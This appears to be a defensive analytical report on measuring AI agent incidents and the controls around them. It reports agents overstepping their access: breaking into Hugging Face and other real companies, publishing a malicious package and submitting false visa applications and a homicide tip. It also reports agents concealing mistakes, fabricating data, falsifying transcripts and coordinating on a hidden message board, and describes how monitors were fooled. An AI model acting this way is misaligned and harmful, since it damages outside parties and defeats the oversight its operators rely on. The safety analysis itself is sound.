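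| Work moved to unapproved tools | Agent tasks compared with total workload, plus network logs and anonymous surveys | Employees are doing the work by hand |

Suppose the firm adds a second approval and the number of high-tier tasks falls from 20,000 to 14,000, while customers send as many requests as before. The number of events may fall too, but the firm needs to find out who or what is handling the other 6,000 requests. If employees are pasting customer data into personal chatbot accounts, the control has moved some of the risk to where the firm records nothing.

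It can be difficult to judge whether a refusal was justified. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that reviewers agreed only moderately on which of 125 agent actions were risky. The firm should therefore have at least two people independently review a sample of refusals before concluding that the approver is too strict.

An approval step can be both too burdensome and too weak, because people who face too many requests stop reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify this "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, because otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds of prompts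 in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do.

A high approval rate is hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines permission decisions by software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. But fewer careful approvals don't always mean less oversight. The Singapore Consensus cites evidence that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often.

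Tests in which the overreaching actions are already known give clearer evidence. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who used human approval accepted 40% of the overreaching actions that appeared in permission prompts. In an initial sample of 94 people, permission rules that users wrote themselves blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than human approval, but allowed about 4 points more of the actions a task required. A firm that measured only one of these effects would miss the trade-off.

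Extra approvals can increase harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models this by comparing a reviewer who receives five requests with one who receives hundreds and misses a malicious action among them. The firm could face the same problem if it sent all 400,000 middle-tier tasks to the high tier's approvers, who now handle 20,000. If fatigue cut the share of high-tier events they stopped from 95% to 80%, that tier would have 4 recorded incidents a quarter instead of 1.

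### What another control would be worth

The firm can decide where another control is worthwhile by comparing its cost with the losses it would prevent. In the table, the assumed losses average $1,000, $20,000 and $1 million per incident, and the control is assumed to halve the number of incidents.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| Average loss per incident | $1,000 | $20,000 | $1 million |
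| Total loss | $10,000 | $240,000 | $1 million |
| Tasks | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Loss per task | 0.5 cents | 60 cents | $50 |
| Value of halving the loss, per task | 0.25 cents | 30 cents | $25 |

A control that costs 5 cents a task would pay for itself only in the middle and high tiers. In the low tier, the firm would spend $100,000 to prevent $5,000 in losses. In the middle tier it would spend $20,000 to prevent $120,000, and in the high tier $1,000 to prevent $500,000.

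Under-recording doesn't change this answer. If the firm records only 10% of the low tier's incidents, the true number is 100, and halving it is worth 2.5 cents a task, which is half the cost of the control. The control would have to prevent every incident to break even. In the other tiers, correcting for missed incidents would strengthen the case for the control.

The average for the high tier is the least reliable figure because it is based on only one incident. But the control would still pay for itself if a typical incident cost more than $2,000. At the assumed loss of $1 million, it would need to prevent only 0.1% of the tier's losses to cover its cost. This low threshold matters because the tier already has an approver, and a second safeguard might catch few of the remaining mistakes.

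The calculation can give a different answer for part of a tier. In the earlier example, fee letters caused 8 of the low tier's 10 recorded incidents. Based on the records, halving those incidents is worth 4 cents per fee letter, just too little to justify the control. But only 10% of incidents are recorded, so the corrected value is 40 cents. The firm should therefore add the control to fee letters, even though using it across the whole tier would waste money.

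The firm can use the same approach to test whether an existing control is worth keeping. If each high-tier approval takes three minutes of an employee's time at $40 an hour, it costs $2, or $40,000 for the quarter. If the approver stopped all 19 near misses, the step pays for itself as long as each would have cost more than about $2,100 on average. The firm can estimate that figure from the possible harm it graded for each near miss, using likely losses as well as the worst credible ones. The firm should also add the cost of delays and wrongly blocked tasks to the $40,000.

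### A study that set tiers from public incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* proposes three tiers of oversight based on 480 public incidents, but it doesn't make this kind of comparison. It searches incident reports for signs that organisations had followed parts of the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary US framework. The share of incidents with apparent non-compliance, which guides its tiers, ranged from 60% to 87% depending on the type of risk.

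These percentages can't justify the tiers, because they leave out how often each type of system goes wrong. Suppose one type causes 100 incidents per million uses, 87% of them involving non-compliance, while another causes 1,000, 60% of them involving non-compliance. By percentage alone, the first would seem to need stricter oversight, although the second goes wrong ten times as often.

The figures also don't show whether compliance prevents incidents. In 77% of the incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires. If 77% of all AI systems in use also lack such monitoring, systems with and without it have incidents equally often. If only 40% lack it, those systems have incidents about five times as often as the rest. The study has no figure for systems without incidents, so its data can't show which is true. Many of the organisations also had no duty to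 comply when the incidents happened, since the sample starts in 2020 and the EU adopted the Act in June 2024.

The study's most striking result is partly circular. Of the 24 incidents that organisations found through internal monitoring, 87.5% counted as fully or partly compliant with the monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders found. But the study used how an incident was found as part of its evidence of compliance, so internal detection helped an incident count as compliant. The study acknowledges that the 24 cases may come from unusually well-run organisations and don't prove that monitoring caused the difference, but it still uses them to suggest that compliance could rise from below 10% to above 85%.

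Strict oversight of safety failures may still be sensible, because these failures can kill people. To support the proposed tiers with event data, the study would need to include how many systems of each type are in use, which controls they have and how much harm their incidents cause.

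## Where the AI incidents disclosed in 2026 occurred

The events that AI developers disclosed in 2026 test the method better than most public records do, because the developers often identified the setting and which controls were missing. The invented firm sorts its agents by the consequences of their work, but these events are easier to compare by setting.

| Disclosure | Setting | What happened | Controls reduced or absent |
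|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | In-house evaluation, after earlier signs in training | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems | Production safeguards off, and no monitoring of the agents' reasoning |
| Anthropic, July and September | Evaluation, in environments that a partner built | Models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents | Safeguards off, internet left open by mistake, little real-time monitoring |
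| UK AI Security Institute, August | Evaluation by a government body | Agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet | Safeguards off for Claude Mythos 5, internet access given on purpose |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation | Six cases, including concealed mistakes and files uploaded to public sites | Security controls that OpenAI considers insufficient |
| Anthropic, October | Evaluation and internal use | Models submitted visa applications and a false police tip | Tight limits on live web access |

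### The Hugging Face breach and its precursors

The breach happened during ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

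A precursor is an event that completes some of the steps leading to a severe incident. OpenAI's technical report dates several of them:

| Date | Setting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Training | An agent leaves a note in a shared software service, asking other agents for a missing file. Others soon join in. |
| 26 May | Training | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team notices both the messages and the internet access. |
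| 26 June | Evaluation | Agents gain administrator access to the shared service. |
| 27 June | Evaluation | An alert leads responders to the messages, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4 July | Evaluation | Heavy agent activity causes an outage of the service. |
| 5–7 July | Evaluation | OpenAI discovers the intrusion, rebuilds the service and resumes its evaluations. |
| 8 July | Evaluation | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board. |
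| 10–13 July | Evaluation | Agents obtain credentials for Hugging Face accounts, then break into its production systems. |
| 19 July | Evaluation | An alert about OpenAI's own systems prompts the company to stop the evaluations. |

OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first sighting of unintended internet access and the break-in. The leaders handling the July response didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, even though on-call staff had linked an alert to it eight days earlier. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the evaluations restart, and within about a day agents had a new way to communicate.

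Each sign could have looked like a different kind of problem. The May messages were odd behaviour in training, the June alert was a security matter, and the July outage began as a reliability fault. A shared label for the cause, like the one recommended for the firm's log, might have linked them.

At least two of the precursors count as incidents under the definition used here, so a log that used it would have contained them before the evaluations resumed. On 26 May, agents in a separate research workload used other people's Hugging Face credentials to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July breach, but it was still unauthorised access to outside accounts. The administrator access in June was an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

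In July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Hugging Face itself detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before the alert at OpenAI.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and the people who investigated the 27 June alert let the run continue.

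OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to analyse the incident, but their assignment covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed signs in May and June therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents across six of those runs. In each, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and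 its partner Irregular had left the connection open.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, and then entered a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped once it worked out that the target was real. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, so waiting for complaints would not have revealed them.

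The first search also missed a batch of transcripts with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. An initial scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

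Finding all four incidents again is only weak evidence that the search misses few, because a search that missed 30% of such incidents would still have a 24% chance of finding all four. The initial scan could also miss harm that left no sign of internet access.

These searches provide two possible denominators, which give rates that differ by a factor of about 3,000. Six runs out of 141,006 is 4.3 per 100,000, with a 95% Poisson interval of 1.6 to 9.3. The interval should be wider, because four of the six runs came from the same faulty evaluation. Dividing all seven affected runs by 481 million transcripts gives 0.0015 per 100,000, but that total includes training, subagent logs and many tasks unrelated to hacking. A better denominator for the risk of an open connection would be the number of hacking evaluations in which the internet was open.

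In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, clearer signs that the environment was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, although it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised it. Clear instructions about permitted targets might therefore have helped with Opus 4.7, but signs of a real environment did not reliably stop Mythos 5.

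Anthropic checked which of its controls would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. The classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the automatic checks in its coding tool would have blocked two. A new monitor that reviews reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because its verdict followed the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Any organisation that relies on an agent's own account of its work would have the same weakness.

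### Other disclosures

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents took unsanctioned action in about 8% of attempts at one challenge. According to the AI Incident Database, the tests involved agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The 8% rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 4.3 per 100,000, because the Institute's figure covers any unsanctioned action on one challenge, while Anthropic's covers only break-ins, across many evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

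OpenAI's six September cases came from training and evaluation and involved unreleased models, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. Apart from the 27 altered summaries, Fried and Sabin describe these cases:

- Models in training tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for exposed access keys, then fabricated earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones.
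- Models twice uploaded task material to public file-hosting services without asking.
- Models used an internal software service to exchange answers between separate training tasks.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public sites, despite instructions to use only local files.

Some of these would not pass the firm's near-miss test. An invented figure in a training exercise harms nobody even if every control fails, because nobody relies on it. Publishing a workbook could cause harm if it contained private data. If the model used someone else's access key, that would be an incident. OpenAI's list is therefore useful for learning how models misbehave, but counting its six entries as equivalent events would be misleading.

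OpenAI's agents used other outside sites besides the German wiki. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* mentions a report that independent investigators had found more than 10 previously undisclosed websites that the agents used to communicate. A website's owner may see what an agent posted without knowing whether it came from training, evaluation or a customer's task, so the developer usually has to supply that information.

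In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four more kinds of behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data reserved for authorised or paying users, and got around limits on its web tool. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal real-world impact.

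The State Department said an Anthropic model had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department processed none of them. Anthropic counts at most one event per task, so the 20 applications might count as fewer than 20 events. Philadelphia police also received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model. A grader might score the tip low for actual harm but much higher for possible harm, since detectives could have pursued an innocent person.

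There may be far more events than these. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes from testing and the real world. They included failed attempts to bypass safeguards, and some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. Most had caused no known harm. Many probably wouldn't count as incidents or near misses in this report, so the total can't be added to the confirmed break-ins.

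### What the cluster in training and evaluation shows

Almost all the events in the table came from training or evaluation, partly because controls there were weak. Both companies had removed safeguards to measure what their models could do, so they depended more on isolation and monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the environment. In its security work that spring, it had overlooked evaluations, especially those in partners' environments, and it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. At OpenAI, the monitor behind the March figures covered coding agents, but the evaluation that led to the breach had no equivalent monitor.

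OpenAI also has evidence that doesn't depend on event counts, from a test it built to measure how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Giving the model the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's public products could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. The tasks were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the difference. But the experiments were preliminary, and a rerun may not reproduce everything that happened in July.

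These disclosures don't establish that events are more frequent in evaluation than in public use. After July, developers searched evaluations and training especially hard. Anthropic first searched its hacking evaluations, then other evaluations, training environments and further logs. If developers recorded a much larger share of events there than in customers' work, evaluations would look riskier even if the true rates were equal. By contrast, METR believes that most of the public cases in its own catalogue came from real use.

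Gaps in disclosure rules can further distort the record of where incidents occur. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the breach. If so, the public may learn about such a model only when its developer chooses to disclose it.

Data on exposure, meaning the number of runs or tasks in which an incident could have occurred, are also missing. Mills's sources said that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If 30,000 episodes occurred in 300,000 runs, the rate would be 10%. If they occurred in 481 million transcripts, it would be about 6 per 100,000. Comparing either rate with the rate in customers' use would require a count of similar tasks that customers ran.

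The tasks also gave agents a reason to hack, and some may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board. Agents given more time to reason were also more likely to take part. Agents have much less reason to hack when a customer asks for a meeting summary.

Even so, hacking exercises can't explain all of the incidents. In early May, before the first note on the message board, an agent tried to get around its internet restrictions because a spreadsheet task depended on files it couldn't open. Several of OpenAI's September cases also involved missing information, and two of Anthropic's incidents began when Claude couldn't reach its fictional target. Ordinary office work can also be impossible to finish by permitted means. The firm's middle-tier agent could face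 this problem whenever a supplier's record is locked or incomplete, so the firm should test for it.

The controls were too weak for these evaluations, whatever the event rate. Capable models had instructions to attack a target, their usual safeguards were off, and nobody could reliably stop them once isolation failed. The evidence doesn't justify treating evaluation as riskier than public use, or relaxing the controls on public use. Anthropic's replays suggest that the public-use controls would have stopped its most serious incidents.

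### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym in July and, by 25 July, had halted all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Mills reports that in September OpenAI announced another pause, in training its most capable models.

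OpenAI also strengthened isolation by putting separate network barriers around each workload and around the wider computing cluster, so that one failure shouldn't open a path to the internet. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in all training and evaluation where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

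Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its search. It resumed them after adding a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk evaluations to stronger isolation, paused riskier training environments for several weeks and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents. Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now check that the environment is sealed and the task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor it in real time.

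Some of Anthropic's work on the models' behaviour began before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The result supports fixing such environments but doesn't show how many real incidents the work prevented. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, so better detection alone wouldn't have been enough.

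The August measures focused on hacking evaluations, escapes from test environments and riskier training. Nineteen of the 20 visa applications were also from August, which suggests that live web access needed its own limits. Anthropic has since cut live web access for internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). It has also delayed its next large pretraining run until at least January 2027, according to a summary published alongside EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

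## What minor events can and cannot show about severe ones

Severe incidents are usually too rare for a count to be useful. The firm's high tier had only one incident in a quarter, and the worst incidents its managers can imagine have never happened. Minor events are much more common, but workplace safety specialists have argued for decades about when they are a good guide to severe ones.

### Heinrich's accident triangle

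In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an early writer on accident prevention, proposed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. Safety managers usually draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many also believe that minor and major accidents have similar causes. If so, a company that removes the causes of its minor accidents should have fewer major ones too.

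The evidence for the ratio is weak. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Heinrich's original files don't exist, so nobody can check his work, and he changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explanation. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) rejects the idea that cutting minor accidents cuts severe ones by the same proportion. He argues that deaths and serious injuries often happen without any warning from lesser events.

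The best evidence for a weaker version of the triangle comes from mining. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) studied 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to see whether mines with more incidents in one year were more likely to have a death in the next. They examined each type of incident separately, then adjusted for hours worked and for the other types.

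| Incident in the previous year | Number recorded | Odds ratio for a death | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

An odds ratio of 1.08 means that each extra event is associated with 8% higher odds of a death the following year. The associations weaken after adjustment, partly because mines with more working hours tend to have more events of every kind, including deaths. After adjustment, events without injury are still a warning sign, but ordinary injuries are not.

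One possible reason is that when no one is injured, mines have to report only the more dangerous kinds of event, such as explosions, fires and roof falls. About 75% of the no-injury events in the study were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, which could easily have killed someone. This explanation would support recording near misses by the harm they could have caused, as the firm's test does. But the study didn't adjust for the type of mine. Roof falls happen underground, so reports of them may partly just reflect which mines are underground, and those mines could be more dangerous for other reasons.

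The study doesn't support a fixed ratio. Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 events without injury raise the risk of a death as much as one permanently disabling injury. But odds ratios multiply, so the number is about 25 using the unadjusted figures and about 16 using the adjusted ones. The pattern also changed when they graded injuries by the number of working days lost. They conclude that fewer minor incidents should lead to fewer severe ones, but by "an unknown proportion". This goes a little beyond their evidence, because poor management could cause both kinds of incident without one leading to the other. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a later study, also found that minor incidents can predict deaths the following year, with significant caveats. It used the same regulator's databases, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

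### Low injury rates at Texas City

A falling count of minor events can coincide with a growing risk of disaster. On 23 March 2005, contract workers at BP's Texas City refinery attended a lunch celebrating their excellent injury record. Shortly afterwards, an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180 (Insurance Journal, 2012). Five years later, company officials praised the Deepwater Horizon crew for its low injury rate on the day the drilling rig exploded.

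In Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'*, Bill Hoyle, a former investigations manager at the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), said that BP's Texas City refinery had a very low injury rate while its process safety programme was "in shambles". Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases from the plant. Managers had cut the number of operators, the training budget and maintenance spending. They had also decided against replacing a 1950s drum for venting chemicals, partly because of the cost. EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reports that improving injury rates gave BP's executives a false sense of security. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists how BP measured process safety as a key issue.

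Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as slips and falls. Better footwear and tidier walkways can reduce these accidents while pipes corrode and alarms fail. Similarly, a drop in the number of wrong fees in letters written by the firm's agents is weak evidence of whether an agent could delete the customer database. To judge that risk, the firm would do better to track agents with permission to delete data, attempted deletions and backups that fail to restore.

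### Weighting events by the safeguards that remained

Nuclear regulators start from the severe outcome and work out how close each event came to it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its accident sequence precursor programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged a reactor core. Analysts adjust a risk model of the plant to show what failed in the event, then calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to core damage.

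The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage given that event is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its main supply of water to the steam generators. Operators then cut off the emergency supply by mistake, and a relief valve failed to close. The core was not damaged, but the NRC put the probability of damage at one in 100, so this one event counts as much as 10,000 events at the one-in-a-million threshold.

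Analysts also look for problems that overlap. Suppose an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and engineers find that it hasn't worked since the previous test. If the plant's other generator was out for maintenance for five days of that month, the plant had no working backup on those days, even though separate reports on the two generators could each look routine.

A simple count of events can miss most of the risk. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 74 precursors over ten years, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. The programme's method doesn't require analysing every event in detail. In 2024 it screened out 141 of 165 reports at the first stage.

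The firm can use a simple version for its near misses:

expected incidents = near misses × chance that the safeguard fails

Multiplying the number of near misses by the failure rate of the safeguard that stopped them gives the average number of incidents the firm would have each time if the same set of near misses recurred many times. Suppose a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 times stopped 100 near misses, and another that fails once in 20 times stopped 10. The expected number of incidents is 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1 for the larger group and 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 for the smaller one. The smaller group therefore deserves more attention if the possible harms are similar. If they differ, the firm should multiply each figure by the likely loss per incident. If that loss is $1 million in the larger group and $20,000 in the smaller one, the expected losses are $100,000 and $10,000, so the larger group matters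 more.

A safeguard's failure rate is hard to estimate, especially when it rarely fails. To be reasonably confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 times, the firm would need about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure. If the firm had run only 100 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and the expected number of incidents in the larger group could be 3 instead of 0.1.

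Testing a safeguard with planted requests can also reveal incidents missing from the log. The high tier has 19 recorded near misses and one incident. If the approver stopped all 19 and lets through one planted request in 20, the record looks about right. If the approver lets through one in five, about five harmful actions probably got through, so the log may be missing four incidents.

### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

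The nuclear method works best when people understand the steps to a severe incident. The firm knows how a wrong bank detail becomes a lost payment, so it can estimate the chance that each check fails. The steps to loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably restrain or stop AI systems, are less well understood. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that there is no established way to divide loss of control into steps and give each a probability.

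*Documented AI Agent Incidents* weights METR's 44 cases more roughly. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the top level, an agent resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. A reviewer can't add up the levels to get an expected number of incidents, because they aren't probabilities.

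In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived. In 5, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had been using it.

That finding was soon out of date. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the Hugging Face breach in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts checked, though only on a small scale.

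The catalogue also can't show which company's agents are worst, because a count by company would penalise the one that disclosed the most. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post.

Whether these cases warn of something much worse depends on which severe event people fear. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) concludes that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them, or to appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The cases are therefore good evidence about agents that pursue a task recklessly, as agents did before the Hugging Face breach, but weaker evidence about an agent that seeks power for its own sake. Such an agent would take some of the same steps, such as breaking out of a test environment, but from a different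 motive, and fixing the causes of reckless behaviour might not remove that motive.

### Harms that have never happened

Carlucci and colleagues note that there has been no catastrophic loss of control, so an event log can't give a rate for one. The best reason to consult the log anyway is that it may contain precursors, but other evidence is needed for what those precursors can't show about severe events.

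METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It considers whether agents have the means, motive and opportunity. Most of the evidence on means comes from capability evaluations, while past incidents help in assessing motive and tests of safeguards help in assessing opportunity. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it highly robust against attempts to find it or shut it down.

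An organisation can also list the losses it can't accept and work backwards to the control failures that could cause them. Carlucci and colleagues did this for a generic AI company, using public documents. They found that the documents name someone who can expand a deployment but nobody who can scale it back. A company can correct such a gap before anything goes wrong. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might list different hazards, so an organisation shouldn't treat one list as complete.

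A written safety argument can combine these kinds of evidence. It lists the reasons a system is safe enough and the assumptions behind that conclusion. A single recorded event can disprove one of those assumptions even if it barely changes a rate. For example, if one assumption is that agents can't reach the internet, the argument should be reopened as soon as any agent does, whether or not it harms anyone.

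Outsiders can check such arguments if they have enough access. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it saw an unredacted copy and a draft of the company's internal review. But voluntary checks have limits. For the 2026 risk report, METR let companies withdraw without public notice, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

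### New models that make old rates obsolete

A safeguard's failure rate can change even if nobody alters it. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) describes tests in which some agents pursued a second, hidden task while another model monitored them. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. A monitor that misses one harmful action in 20 from this year's agents may therefore miss many more from next year's.

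The firm can test the safeguard against the new model before giving the model access to real accounts, then recalculate the weights. If the safeguard's failure rate rises from one in 20 to one in five, 10 near misses of the same kind correspond to 2 expected incidents instead of 0.5. The firm can still draw test cases from old records of what earlier agents did wrong.

Tests of the safeguard won't reveal entirely new behaviour, so the firm also needs fresh capability evaluations. These go out of date too. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months of its assessment, and tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026.

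### One model failing everywhere at once

Incident rates can also mislead when many agents run on the same model. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an incident in a year. If they fail independently, they will cause one incident a year on average, with about a 37% chance of none. If they all fail together because of a shared flaw, the average is the same, but they have a 99.9% chance of causing no incidents and a 0.1% chance of causing 1,000. A year without incidents is then almost no evidence of safety.

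The Hugging Face breach is a real example of agents acting together. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the message board as the attack grew, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. The agents ran on a few models and read the same messages, so their choices weren't independent.

Safeguards can share weaknesses as well. If an AI reviewer and an AI monitor each miss one harmful action in 20, both should miss the same action only one time in 400 if their errors are independent. If they run on the same model and have the same blind spot, both could miss one in 20. The firm can check by giving both the same planted requests and measuring how often a request gets past both. It should use that rate to weight near misses, instead of multiplying the separate rates.

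Some flaws remain that no test has triggered. A safety argument should therefore consider what would happen if every copy of a model failed on the same day, and whether people could stop them all.

### Agents that hide their actions

If agents get better at concealing what they do, the number of recorded events will fall even as the risk grows. Storing logs where agents can't change them makes concealment harder, as does comparing those logs with records from outside systems, such as a bank's list of payments.

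Random sampling can find deception that nobody has reported. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to score sessions for overselling, where an agent suggests its work is more complete or better checked than it is, and for weakening the oversight or review of its work. Sampling can show how often such behaviour occurs, which METR's catalogue can't. But a judge that reads only transcripts could miss an action an agent has removed from them.

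Adversarial testing can show some of what minor events cannot. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks current models would find it very hard to evade monitors because they rely on written reasoning for difficult tasks, and a monitor can read that reasoning. This protection could weaken if future models no longer need to write their reasoning down.

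Tests in which a person plays the attacker also help with agents that behave well only when they think someone is watching. An ordinary evaluation of such an agent might find nothing wrong. A test with a human attacker doesn't depend on how the real agent behaves when tested. It shows whether the safeguards could stop a determined agent, but not how likely the real agent is to try to get past them.

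### Slow and diffuse harms

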